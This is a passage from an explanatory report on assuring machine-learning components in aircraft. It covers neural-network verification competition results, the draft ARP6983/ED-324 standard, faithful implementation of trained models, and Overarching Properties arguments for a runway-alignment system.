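The table gives the winner's results on a selection of problems, including two sets from the competition's extended track.

| Network | Inputs | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance, monotonicity problems | 5 | 13,000 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
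| Aircraft taxiing controller | 4 | 203,000 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
| Collins bearing monitor | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 150,528 | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Larger Collins Aerospace network | 1.2 million | 1.8 million | 0 | 6 | 0 |

A network's size alone is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. *Bounding the Black Box* describes exact verification as intractable beyond a few thousand neurons, but the winner proved all 18 properties of VGG16, which has 138 million parameters. However, some of those properties allow only one pixel to change, and a narrow property of a huge network can be easier to settle than a broad property of a smaller one. The transformers were far smaller than VGG16, yet 77 of their 200 problems remained unsolved after 100 seconds each.

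Progress on small networks is clearer. ACAS Xu is a family of collision avoidance networks for drones, and the original researchers sometimes needed days to check one property. Three tools have now solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, with less than two minutes allowed for each. Seven tools also solved all 62 bearing monitor problems. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the same three kinds of property for this monitor. The robustness and monotonicity properties are local, and the third kind requires the estimate to stay in a stated range whenever the inputs are in stated ranges. For the robustness problems, the proposers disturbed only 2 to 16 of the network's inputs.

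Properties of vision networks used in aviation can also be proved, at least limited ones. Tutorial slides from ANITI (2026), an AI institute in Toulouse, include local stability for runway detection. The competition's object detector was a simplified version of YOLO, the kind of network that MLEAP used to find aircraft damage, and it takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels. The winner proved 66 of 72 properties, each requiring that at least one predicted box still identify the object after a small disturbance. A detector could satisfy these properties and still report objects that aren't there.

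Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it becomes less accurate. In one set of experiments described by Ladner and colleagues, a specially trained classifier correctly sorted 83.5% of photographs into ten categories. For 66.0% of the photographs, a verifier could prove that the answer was correct and would stay the same if each color value changed by up to 2 steps out of 255. Ordinary networks classify about 94% of such photographs correctly. An applicant might accept that loss of accuracy for a simple advisory function, but it would be hard to justify if the extra errors on ordinary images outweighed the benefit of the proofs.

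A verifier can have bugs too. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organizers counted as incorrect or that lacked a required counterexample. One unfinished tool gave 955 such answers, and the winner gave one. The runner-up gave none, although its developers produced it in two months, mostly by directing an AI coding model. Another tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, but the rules treat a proof as correct until another tool finds a counterexample, so some of those proofs could be false. An applicant who relied on a proof for certification would need evidence that the tool was sound. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that others can check.

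Rounding is another problem because many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while networks run with limited precision. The organizers fixed one version of the software as a reference, but acknowledge that a counterexample very close to a limit may not violate that limit on another system. A proof with a comfortable margin is therefore more useful to an applicant than one that barely succeeds.

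### From tested neighborhoods to the whole ODD

Stability proofs around tested inputs can leave out the part of the network that contains a fault. Suppose a developer has tested the fuel caution on thousands of flights, none colder than −38 °C, and proves that the output is stable around every test point for temperature errors of up to 2 °C. The second hidden unit becomes active only below −40 °C, so it is 0 throughout these regions and the weight of −3 is always multiplied by zero. The developer could replace that weight with −3,000 and every proof would remain valid.

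Testing at colder points helps only if the test checks the right property. At 300 kg and −55 °C, with the same errors of 50 kg and 2 °C, the score never rises above 2.5 − 3 × 1.3 = −1.4. The caution stays off throughout the region, so the network passes a stability check while giving a dangerous answer at every point. Vidot and colleagues accordingly describe adversarial robustness as only a partial demonstration of the intended function.

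A developer can close the gaps between test points by covering the input space with adjoining regions and verifying each one. This is practical for a few inputs. If the developer divides each input's range into ten parts, five inputs give 100,000 regions, and a verifier can often treat many of them together. The bearing monitor has at least 400 inputs, which would give at least 10⁴⁰⁰ regions. In the competition, three tools solved all 12 problems that required a property to hold throughout a bounded state space, but those systems had only two to six state variables.

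The taxiing controller in the table suggests a way around this for cameras. Its developers attached a second network that generates the camera image from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for variations in the scene. The verifier can then work with four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, but the proof applies only to images that the second network can generate. If that network's training images all showed a strut at the bottom of the frame, it would probably generate the strut every time, and the proof would not reveal whether the controller depended on it.

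Another option is to accept a guarantee that is less than certain. ANITI reports that a probabilistic approach with at least 99.99% confidence can tighten robustness certificates by factors of about 1.8 and 3.5 compared with worst-case analysis. This approach may suit random sensor noise, but it assumes a distribution of disturbances, so it offers less protection against unexpected inputs.

Formal verification is most convincing when engineers can state what should happen across a large region. *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain* describes using a verifier on two Boeing systems to find the conditions for safe operation or generate counterexamples. In separate work on a Boeing collision avoidance network, Cofer and two colleagues proved that the aircraft always turned away from a dangerously close intruder flying in the same direction. Because they had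 also thought to check oncoming intruders, they found an unintended behavior in which the aircraft did not turn away from one at the minimum distance.

The expected behavior is less clear in the monotonicity problems for collision avoidance. The tools found a counterexample to each of the 50 problems, but a counterexample is a fault only if the network was supposed to be monotonic in that respect. A verifier cannot determine this, so engineers have to check the requirements.

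For the fuel caution, meeting the two requirements would rule out unintended behavior in the network's on-off output, because together they prescribe that output for every amount of fuel at any temperature. A verifier applied to the whole ODD would immediately find the fault at low temperatures. If −3 were replaced with 0, it would prove that the network meets both requirements. The result would hold in flight provided that the version on the aircraft matched the verified one.

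Few learned functions have complete requirements. A network that replaces a lookup table comes close, because the table gives the right answer for every listed input. However, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) reports that researchers had used formal verification to prove selected properties of such networks, but had not proved that the networks match the intended policy across the whole discretized input space. The ten standard ACAS Xu properties leave much of the system's behavior unspecified, so a network could satisfy all ten and still give unwanted advice in situations they don't cover.

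## What does the joint SAE and EUROCAE standard require?

SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The draft would require developers to control the data, training and verification of a learned component, and then to show that the software or hardware on the aircraft reproduces the trained model. Showing this is a large part of the standard. A proof or test result for a trained network applies in flight only if the version on the aircraft behaves the same way. Developers can use DO-178C's methods to find behavior that implementers added, but those methods do not reveal unwanted behavior that the model learned, because a correct implementation reproduces it too.

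### The 2021 Statement of Concerns

SAE's committee G-34 and EUROCAE's working group WG-114 began working together in 2019, with members from industry, universities and the authorities. They first asked whether existing standards would work for machine learning. They published their answer in SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), a 61-page report known as the Statement of Concerns and numbered AIR6988 by SAE and ER-022 by EUROCAE. SAE International describes it as a gap analysis of how and why existing standards "cannot be reliably used". According to AIN (2021), an aviation news service, it also surveys AI techniques, proposes uses for them in the air and on the ground, and sets out a staged plan for a new standard.

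The committee summarized the problem for the FAA in a presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). Existing standards are based on the assumptions that engineers work from explicit knowledge, such as requirements and models, that people design software so that others can explain and audit it, and that source code traces to functional requirements. With machine learning, data drive the engineering, and nobody can directly understand a complex model's design. The committee adds that the machine develops the low-level design, which engineers cannot trace directly to what the function needs.

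That last point amounts to treating the weights as a design. Under DO-178C, a reviewer can ask why each low-level requirement exists, but training produces the equivalent detail in the weights without any stated reasons.

Unintended behavior was a separate concern. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work at Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, summarize the Statement of Concerns in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They list "minimizing unintended behaviors" among the Statement's challenges, because unexpected behavior is harder to predict, and harder to find by conventional validation and verification, when a component is developed from data. They also link such behavior to gaps in the training data, as with the fuel caution whose training data included no cold flights with low fuel.

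"Minimizing" is a more modest aim than DO-178C's, which is confidence that there is no unintended functionality, but the word may come from the summary rather than the original. SAE sells the full report and publishes only its abstract and rationale, so people who haven't bought it can't check how the committee defined unintended behavior or how much of it the committee thought a developer could eliminate.

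### The machine learning constituent

The committee builds the standard around the machine learning constituent, a concept it shares with EASA. Developers draw a boundary around the models and the data processing needed to run them, and treat everything inside "as a single entity for assurance purposes". This prevents a common gap in verification. If a developer verified a runway detector on carefully resized images, but the aircraft's software resized them differently, the results would not apply, even if the network were unchanged. Because the resizing is inside the constituent, the developer has to verify it along with the network.

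A constituent can contain several "items" or be part of a single one. Items are the individual pieces of software or hardware that developers assure under DO-178C for software or DO-254 for hardware. A runway detector with several items might prepare images in one program and run its network on a separate chip. The fuel-caution network would be part of a single item if it were a few lines in a larger fuel management program.

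Safety engineers still analyze the whole system by established methods and pass requirements down to the constituent. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the developer then refines those requirements and sets the constituent's logical architecture, prepares the data, and then designs and trains the model. Validation checks that the requirements are correct and complete, and verification checks the data sets, the descriptions of data processing and the trained model against those requirements. All of this happens in the first half of the W-shaped process that the committee shares with EASA.

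These checks require requirements that exist independently of the data. If the recorded flights were the only specification of the fuel caution, the data would be right by definition, and their lack of cold flights with low fuel could not count as an error. An engineer can call the data incomplete only by comparing them with a requirement that the caution work at every temperature in the ODD. The committee therefore says that system requirements guide the component's performance, the quality of its data and the development process.

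As in DO-178C, the number of objectives a developer must meet and the evidence it must produce depend on how a failure would affect the system, although the first issue of the standard stops at level C. The committee showed the FAA a sample of the objectives for the development life cycle but warned that their number could change. Non-members could read the draft by registering for EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), which ran from August 1 to mid-September. The committee has since revised the draft but has not published the new version. Outsiders therefore cannot check which objectives apply at level C but not at level D, or whether any of them requires a developer to search a trained model for behavior that no requirement calls for.

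### What the committee claims about unintended behavior

In the same presentation, the committee told the FAA that the standard works systematically to limit "development errors and unintended behaviors at the system level". The words "at the system level" are important because a system can contain a network with unwanted behavior and still be safe if other equipment catches the bad outputs, or if a failure would do little harm.

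Most of the measures that the committee lists alongside this claim reduce the harm that an unintended behavior can do, whatever its cause. The standard applies only where the worst effect of a failure is limited. It also covers only supervised models that stop learning before use, which prevents new behavior from appearing in service. The constituent confines what is new to a known part of the system, and safety engineers carry out the usual hazard analysis. None of these measures would help a developer discover that a particular frozen network turns off a low-fuel caution in the cold.

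For the model itself, the committee relies on performance, and it describes safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". This works for errors that someone has measured, but it does not cover the runway detector that relied on approach lights, because that detector performed perfectly on every available image. The presentation also describes a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, "with or without Open Problem Reports". These reports record known defects that remain when the software is approved, so they cannot cover a fault that nobody has found.

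According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA has a different concern, which is that the draft emphasizes the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for model characteristics, such as expected error and sensitivity to small changes in the input, and to show that the deployed system meets them.

This would put more weight on the finished model, but the FAA's definition of unintended behavior is narrower than the one in DO-178C. It classifies a model's output as intended if the input is inside the ODD and unintended otherwise. If the ODD of the fuel caution extended to −60 °C, its failure to activate at −50 °C would count as intended behavior even though it was wrong. The developer would have to find the fault by measuring errors. Under this definition, a monitor that kept the model from running outside its ODD would prevent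 almost all unintended behavior, even if no one had examined what the model had learned.

### Writing the model down

Models are trained in software frameworks such as Keras or PyTorch, which are unsuitable for an aircraft, so someone has to rebuild the trained model for the target computer. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) identifies semantics preservation as the standard's main objective for this stage, which requires the model on the final hardware to keep the meaning of the trained one.

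The draft introduces a document between the two, the machine learning model description. It records the model as a graph of operations with the values of all the weights, and omits anything that concerns only training, such as the loss function. Implementers work from this description in the second half of the W. They follow DO-178C for software and DO-254 for hardware, and the committee does not intend to change either standard. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) presents a hardware design for running networks, along with its compiler. Its developers treat compliance with both standards as a key consideration because they expect ED-324 to rely on them.

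EASA covers this stage in three objectives. Under IMP-04, the applicant identifies every transformation made to the model after training and validates its effect on behavior and performance. Under IMP-05, the applicant turns the result into software or hardware using ordinary development assurance. Under IMP-06, the applicant verifies that none of these steps has adversely altered the model's properties.

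The description restores a form of traceability. Reviewers can trace each routine in the program to an operation in the description, and each constant to a weight. As in conventional software, a routine with no counterpart is one that nobody asked for. But the trace stops at the description, so it shows that the number −3 in the program came from the trained model but not why the model contains it.

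The fuel caution shows how differently the process treats the two kinds of unrequired behavior. Suppose a programmer implementing the network reuses some old code for reading the temperature sensor:

```
if outside_temp_c < -40:
    outside_temp_c = -40
```

The description contains no such limit. If the tests include a temperature below −40 °C, the program's score will differ from the description's. At 300 kg and −50 °C, for example, the description gives a score of −1 and the program gives 2. If the tests include no such temperature, structural coverage analysis will show that the second line never ran. Either way, the developer finds code without a requirement and removes it.

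The stray code had been hiding the learned fault. With the temperature held at −40 °C, the second hidden unit was always 0, so the caution came on whenever fuel was low. Once the code is removed, the program matches the description, and the caution stays off in extreme cold even when fuel is low. By removing the code, the developer has applied DO-178C correctly but made the aircraft less safe. An engineer who wondered why the caution should stay off in the cold could ask the model's designers, but comparing the program with the description would not prompt that question.

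### Exact and approximate copies

*Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) examines how closely an implementation must match the trained model. The researchers, from Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, start with two obvious strategies. An applicant could repeat all the verification of the trained model on the aircraft's version and correct whatever failed. Or the applicant could reverse-engineer the training framework and reproduce every calculation exactly, but this would be very expensive and would apply to only one version of a framework that changes regularly.

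Exact reproduction is hard because computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds 4 and 4 first, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. A network may perform millions of additions, and different software may carry them out in a different order.

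Valot and colleagues define four levels of detail at which the implementation can match the trained model:

| Level | What the description fixes | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| SL0 | The mathematical functions | How the computer stores numbers |
| SL1 | The number format, and what happens when a result is too large for it | The order of operations, and approximations of functions such as the exponential |
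| SL2 | The order of every elementary operation, and those approximations | How the processor carries out and rounds each operation |
| SL3 | The use of registers, memory and arithmetic units, and the rounding rule | Nothing: the outputs are identical |

A higher level allows less discrepancy but takes more effort to reach. Valot and colleagues therefore propose accepting an approximate copy if the developer can show that it keeps the model's verified properties.

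Let f be the true answer, f₁ the trained model and f₂ the version on the aircraft. M is a measure of error, such as the average error, and R is the largest acceptable value. The designers reserve part of the allowance, g, for the implementation, and give the implementers a tolerance ε such that

if |M(f, f₁)| ≤ R − g and |f₁ − f₂| ≤ ε for every input, then |M(f, f₂)| ≤ R.

The simplest case is a limit on average absolute error. If the limit is 0.07 and the trained model's error is 0.053, the implementation may change each output by up to 0.017. If the trained model's error were already 0.07, the implementation would have to reproduce its outputs exactly.

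Other tasks need different calculations. For a classifier, Valot and colleagues shift the scores by ε in the way that lowers accuracy most and measure the drop. For an object detector, they shift the corners of each predicted box to find the smallest possible overlap with the true box. Suppose the true box measures 100 by 100 pixels and the predicted box covers a 90 by 90 area of it, an overlap of 81%. A tolerance of 5 pixels could reduce the predicted box to 85 by 85 and the overlap to 72%. If a detection counts only when the overlap exceeds 75%, the implementation could miss an object that the trained model had found.

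This arrangement divides the work between two teams. The designers compare the trained model with the true answers, and the implementers compare the aircraft's version with the trained model. Valot and colleagues point out that the implementers don't need to know the true answers or the measures of error. Without that information, they cannot recognize a fault that the trained model already contains.

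### Two helicopter models

Valot and colleagues tried the method on two models for helicopters. One estimates the aircraft's weight from 20 quantities, each sampled at 16 points in time, and the other calculates the loads on the aircraft. The researchers had 4,288 verification samples for the weight model and 2,000 for the loads model.

For each model, they calculated a tolerance from each of several measures of error and kept the strictest. For the weight estimator, the tolerance based on the largest error was 0.44, but the tolerance based on R², the share of variation in the true values that the model accounts for, was only 0.008. The strictest tolerance for the loads model was 0.015.

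They then built versions with different number formats and ran them on an Intel server. They also ran versions with the original 32-bit numbers on an NXP T1042, a processor made for embedded systems. The table gives the largest difference from the trained model in each case, along with Valot and colleagues' verdict.

| Version | Weight estimator (tolerance 0.008) | Loads model (tolerance 0.015) |
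|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point, server | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000003, pass |
| 32-bit floating point, embedded processor | 0.0000007, pass | 0.0000007, pass |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.003, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 16-bit floating point (BF16, less precise) | 0.02, fail | 0.01, fail |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004, pass | 0.002, pass |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002, pass | 0.01, fail |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02, fail | 0.03, fail |
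| 10-bit integer | 0.03, fail | 0.1, fail |

The outputs of the versions on the embedded processor differed from those of the trained models by less than one millionth of the output scale, so an applicant with similar hardware could easily meet the tolerance. The result is more useful for smaller number formats, which save memory and time, because it shows how far a developer can reduce precision before the verified properties might no longer hold.

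Two of the verdicts do not follow from the printed figures. For the loads model, differences of 0.01 count as failures although the tolerance is 0.015. The tolerance itself may be too generous, because of how Valot and colleagues calculate it for R² and the mean squared error. They allow for an increase in the squared error of

ε² + 2ε · |bias|,

where the bias is the average of the model's errors, with overestimates and underestimates canceling out. This is correct if the rounding differences are unrelated to the model's own errors, but it is not a worst case. Suppose a model is 0.1 too high on one sample and 0.1 too low on another. Its bias is zero and its mean squared error is 0.01. If the implementation pushes each output another 0.01 in the wrong direction, the mean squared error rises to 0.0121. The formula allows for an increase of 0.0001, and the actual increase is 0.0021.

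Replacing the bias with the average absolute error gives a limit that always holds. With the published figures, this reduces the tolerance to about 0.003 for both models. The two doubtful failures would then be clear, and the FP16 weight estimator would be borderline. The versions on the embedded processor would still pass by a factor of several thousand.

### What checking the implementation can find

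The description of the model has to be unambiguous, and the common formats do not yet meet that requirement. Valot and colleagues used ONNX, a widely supported format for exchanging models, and found that its definitions of some operations lack critical details. They also found that ONNX does not specify what happens when a result is too large for its number format. For example, a signed 8-bit integer can hold values only up to 127, so some implementations compute 127 + 1 as 127 and others as −128.

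The handling of overflow could determine whether the fuel caution works. Suppose the implementers store the first hidden unit, which measures how far fuel has fallen below 500 kg, as a signed 8-bit integer in steps of 3.5 kg. With 40 kg left, the value should be 131, but such an integer can't exceed 127. A computer that stops at 127 turns the caution on, while one that wraps around stores −125 and leaves the caution off with the tank almost empty. If the description doesn't specify how to handle overflow, both programs comply with it. A test near 0 kg would expose the fault here, but in a large network an overflow might occur only with an unusual input. A working group called SONNX has begun to define a version of the format for safety-related use.

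Moving a model between tools also takes manual work, and each step could add or change behavior. Valot and colleagues always had to adjust the exported description before their code generators would accept it. None of the open-source generators they considered could handle the weight estimator's main type of layer, so they rebuilt that model by hand in SCADE, a design tool that generates code for avionics.

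Developers can look for these changes without labeling any data, because the trained model supplies the expected answer for any input. They can run both versions on millions of recorded, simulated or random inputs, including inputs from outside the ODD. If ten million independent inputs produced no difference above the tolerance, the rule of three would put the rate of such differences below 3 in 10 million, at 95% confidence, for inputs drawn in the same way. Checking the learned function itself is harder, because somebody has to know the correct answer for each example.

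The applicant would have to go beyond EASA's minimum to use this advantage. Under IMP-08, the applicant evaluates the inference model on the test set. Valot and colleagues warn that this may be neither sufficient nor appropriate for verifying an implementation. They used the test set in their own experiments for simplicity, so their results establish the tolerance only for those samples. They suggest future work could prove a limit on the difference or bound the probability of exceeding it.

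This works because a frozen model is deterministic, as Pai noted. The frozen models covered by the standard's first issue therefore lack the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" that the scope statement on EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page attributes to AI systems.

Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that when a constituent consists of several items, each item can meet its own requirements while the combination differs too much from the trained model. For example, an image processor and a network chip might each be allowed to change the final output by 0.005. Together they could change it by 0.01, which is more than the weight estimator's tolerance of 0.008. The developer therefore has to assess fidelity again after integration.

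### Still a draft in December 2026

The committee has repeatedly postponed the standard. In 2021 it aimed to publish it in mid-2023. In December 2023 it was still reconciling its members' views on draft 5B at a meeting in Brazil. SAE Update (2024) says about 40 people attended in person and more than 100 online. SAE's first ballot closed on April 7, 2025, and drew about 1,800 comments. That August, the committee told the FAA it had reached draft 7 and planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication for June.

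The standard did not come out in June. In April, EUROCAE's *Broadcast #24* (2026) had moved the target to the third quarter and reported that the group had worked through all the "non-concurrence" comments, in which reviewers object to the draft. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) repeated that target in June. As of early December, EUROCAE still lists ED-324 as a draft and gives a target of December 31, 2026, exactly a year later than it was predicting in mid-2025. The working group's next meeting is on December 7. EUROCAE does not mention the second SAE ballot in any of these updates, so they don't show whether it took place.

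The delay affects EASA's rulemaking. EASA referred to the draft in its first proposal on AI trustworthiness, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA's main concern was whether the standard would be ready in time to support the new rules. EASA will recognize the standard only if it continues to serve both aircraft and air traffic systems, covers a constituent from beginning to end, and reflects practices from a wide range of projects.

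Some of the material that would help applicants will come out after the standard. In August 2025 the committee planned to publish worked use cases in the second quarter of 2026, but EUROCAE now expects them in June 2027, along with a report of supporting information and an analysis of reinforcement learning. If the committee publishes the standard on its new date, the first applicants will have to interpret the objectives without published examples.

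## Can one argue that behavior no requirement asks for is harmless?

A developer who cannot rule out unrequired behavior in a network can try to show that such behavior is harmless. The Overarching Properties allow this kind of argument. They are an alternative basis for approving aircraft equipment that the FAA and NASA are exploring with industry. Engineers at GE have built such an argument for neural networks, first for a backup battery and then for a system that steers an aircraft after touchdown. Their logic is valid, but the conclusion holds only if the developer has identified every dangerous way the network can behave and if other equipment catches the errors that the network's own software cannot. In the steering example, the proposed alarm would not sound if all three networks made the same mistake.

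### The three properties

The FAA began work on the Overarching Properties with a workshop in December 2015. *Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains the version that the working group finished in April 2019. A product that has all three properties deserves approval.

| Property | Meaning | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined intended behavior correctly and completely captures the desired behavior | The developer specified the right product |
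| Correctness | The implementation matches its defined intended behavior under foreseeable operating conditions | The product does the right things |
| Innocuity | Any part of the implementation not required by its defined intended behavior has no unacceptable impact | The product does no wrong things |

The desired behavior is what the stakeholders need, including what safety engineers and regulations require. The defined intended behavior is the written record of that desired behavior, usually a set of requirements. An impact is unacceptable if it "compromises the safety assessment". Foreseeable operating conditions include all known normal and abnormal conditions, and Holloway warns that engineers are more likely to underestimate their range than overestimate it.

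Holloway gives two reasons for not banning everything that the requirements leave out. A developer may want to reuse an existing item but need only part of it. The property also provides extra assurance that derived requirements do not introduce hazards.

The working group assumed that the three properties are sufficient for approval. Since 2016 its members had challenged doubters to describe a product that has all three and still should not fly, and by 2019 nobody had. Holloway acknowledges that this is not proof, and his paper is not official guidance. The group had tried to write fixed criteria for judging whether a product has the properties, but European case studies revealed deficiencies in them. It turned instead to explicit arguments, in which the applicant sets out a claim, the reasoning and the evidence. *An Introduction to Constructing and Assessing Overarching Properties Related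 Arguments (OPRAs)* (Wasson and Holloway, 2022) is a guide to writing them.

### From absence to harmlessness

Under DO-178C, developers normally remove extraneous code even if it is harmless, whereas under innocuity they can keep harmless code. Suppose training had given the fuel-caution network a weight of 0 instead of −3. The second hidden unit would still respond to temperatures below −40 °C, which no requirement mentions, but the network would multiply its output by zero. The unit could not affect the caution, so it would pass as innocuous. With the actual weight of −3, the unit turns off a caution that the crew needs, so the network fails the innocuity test.

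This question is more practical for a network, because training nearly always produces structure that no requirement explains. But answering it depends more on the safety assessment, because a developer who keeps an unrequired part must know what it could do to the aircraft. Holloway adds that the assessment has to cover the whole implementation, since an unrequired part may be harmful only in combination with a required one. The second hidden unit, for example, is dangerous because it can outweigh the first.

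In a large network, nobody can identify the equivalent of that second unit. The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* treats the trained algorithm as the lowest level of requirements and accepts that nobody can trace its weights to the levels above.

The FAA also expects trouble with failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a part can fail and work out the consequences. It warns that a model's anomalous behavior "may not be identified, or even identifiable". It suggests extensive stress testing of the component, followed by further tests of the system and the aircraft. The agency considers the Overarching Properties promising for technologies that don't suit traditional methods, but calls assuring innocuity the "largest challenge for AI". It planned to collect known types of aberrant behavior by the end of 2025 so that designers could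 allow for them.

### A backup battery at level D

The FAA sponsored GE's first attempt. In *Assurance of Machine Learning-Based Aerospace Systems*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2023) studied a battery that powers the flight data recorder for several minutes when the aircraft's normal supply fails. One network estimates the battery's long-term health and another its remaining charge. These estimates would let an airline replace batteries less often. The two failure conditions are loss of backup power and backup power at the wrong time. Both are minor, so the software is level D.

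Paul and colleagues could not identify the parts of a network that no requirement calls for, so they argued indirectly that these parts are harmless. Their premises are that the safety assessment identifies every way the component could fail with an unacceptable impact, and that the component's requirements mitigate all of these failures. If the component also meets its requirements, no unacceptable impact can occur, so no part of the network can cause one. They call this an "ad-hoc solution" for use until somebody finds a principled way to identify those parts.

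Paul and colleagues proposed that a reviewer confirm both premises, that the safety assessment had identified all the failure modes and that the requirements mitigated them. Relying on review is reasonable at level D, where a missed failure has minor consequences. Making the argument also led them to scrutinize the software more than is usual at level D. They paid more attention to the networks' own failure modes, and added protections so that no decision would depend on a network whose inputs lay outside its training data.

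In 2023, extending the approach to higher levels seemed feasible to them. In 2024 they published another level D study as a conference paper and judged that it showed the approach was viable. But they recognized that the test was limited, because a failure of the system would have only minor effects and its operating conditions were simple.

### Steering an aircraft after touchdown

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) presents the team's next, far more demanding example, a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the centerline as it slows down after landing. The FAA sponsored the report and published it in July, but according to a notice at the front, it is not FAA policy and its conclusions do not necessarily represent the agency's views.

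The aircraft has cameras on its nose, left wing and right wing, each with its own network. Each network uses an image to estimate the aircraft's sideways distance from the centerline and the angle between its heading and the runway. A filter in front of each network blocks inputs unlike the training data. The flight management system receives all three sets of estimates, chooses a correction and sends commands to the autopilot. In one version a pilot can override the system, and in the other nobody supervises it.

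Paul and colleagues assume level A because either a loss of steering or incorrect steering could be catastrophic. They chose this level to test their argument against a demanding case. Neither EASA's initial policy nor the first issue of the SAE and EUROCAE standard would allow a learned component in such a role.

They used a public model and data set. The images come from a flight simulator and show a single runway through a camera on the right wing of a Cessna Caravan. The model's creators cropped out the sky and the aircraft's nose, then reduced each image to 8 by 16 gray values. Cropping out the nose removed a possible misleading cue, similar to the strut that the runway detector learned to use. The network is tiny, with about 2,300 parameters if its first layer only holds the 128 gray values.

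The 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images were split almost evenly among four lighting conditions. The creators trained one model for each condition and a fifth model on all four. The table gives each model's mean squared error on the test images, with both outputs combined.

| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
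| Afternoon | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

Paul and colleagues adopted the model trained on all four conditions. It is the best of the five models at night, but its error at night is still four to six times its error in the other conditions. Night had slightly more training images than any other condition, so a shortage of night images cannot be the reason.

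The paper gives no units for these errors, so the table does not show whether an aircraft would leave the runway. If the outputs are in meters and degrees, and nearly all the error is in the distance, a typical error would be about 4 m at night and less than 2 m by day. The averages could also hide a few much larger errors. Every image comes from the camera on the right wing, so there is no evidence of how a network would perform with the other two cameras.

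The example requirements also have a gap. They cover the angle the network computes but not the sideways distance, which is its other output. Taken literally, this makes half of the network's output unrequired behavior, and an error in the distance could be catastrophic. The omission is probably an oversight in a list meant only as an illustration, but it shows how much a judgment about Innocuity depends on getting the requirements right first.

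### The argument, premise by premise

The component in this argument consists of one filter and one network. Paul and colleagues count any behavior of the component as a failure condition if it could contribute to an unacceptable impact, even when nothing has malfunctioned. This includes a wrong answer on a valid but unfamiliar image, which they consider normal for a network. The full reasoning needs four premises:

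1. The safety assessment identifies every failure condition of the component.
2. A requirement on the component, or on the equipment that receives its output, mitigates each of them.
3. The component meets its requirements.
4. The receiving equipment meets its requirements.

Paul and colleagues present the first two as the premises for Innocuity. The third comes from their separate argument for Correctness. The fourth is an assumption that engineers would check separately, for example under DO-178C.

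Suppose some unrequired part of the network did have an unacceptable impact. It could do so only through the component's behavior, and that behavior would be a failure condition by definition. Under the first premise, the developer would have identified this failure condition, and under the second, a requirement would mitigate it. If the component and the other equipment meet their requirements, the impact must be acceptable, which contradicts the assumption.

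This argument does not require the developer to find the part of the network that produces the behavior, which helps when nobody can interpret the network. But it provides no information about the network, so its conclusion depends entirely on premises the developer has to establish. Paul and colleagues do not prescribe how to establish them.

One way to examine such an argument is to look for defeaters. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes a defeater as a doubt about part of an argument, which engineers can investigate until they confirm or refute it. They can also record it for later assessors. In *Arguing machine learning assurance for certification*, Späth, Varchev and colleagues (2025) applied the Overarching Properties to three public machine learning applications for aviation. According to Paul and colleagues,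 the applications differed in their training processes and data, and the researchers used defeaters to assess the uncertainty in their arguments. Späth and colleagues found some common features, but the strategies for showing assurance differed with the technology and its use. A developer therefore probably needs to look for new doubts before reusing GE's argument, and both of its main premises raise some.

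### Has the developer found every failure condition?

Paul and colleagues list six failure conditions. Two concern the whole system, which could lose its steering or steer incorrectly. Two concern the cameras and networks together, which could fail to provide a correction or provide a dangerously misleading one. The last two concern a single network. It could give a wrong answer because of noise or distortion missing from its training data, or the filter could block its input after a change such as a new sensor calibration. They state that the list is incomplete and that completing it was outside the project's scope.

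They also concede in a footnote that, for "non-deterministic systems operating in real-world environments", it is hard to prove that such a list is complete. A frozen network is deterministic, but completeness is still hard to prove because conditions at a real runway vary endlessly.

The list will omit behavior that nobody anticipated, just as an ODD omits unanticipated conditions. Adversarial attacks, saliency maps, and Späth and Daw's analysis of unseen operating points could add entries, but could not show that the list is complete.

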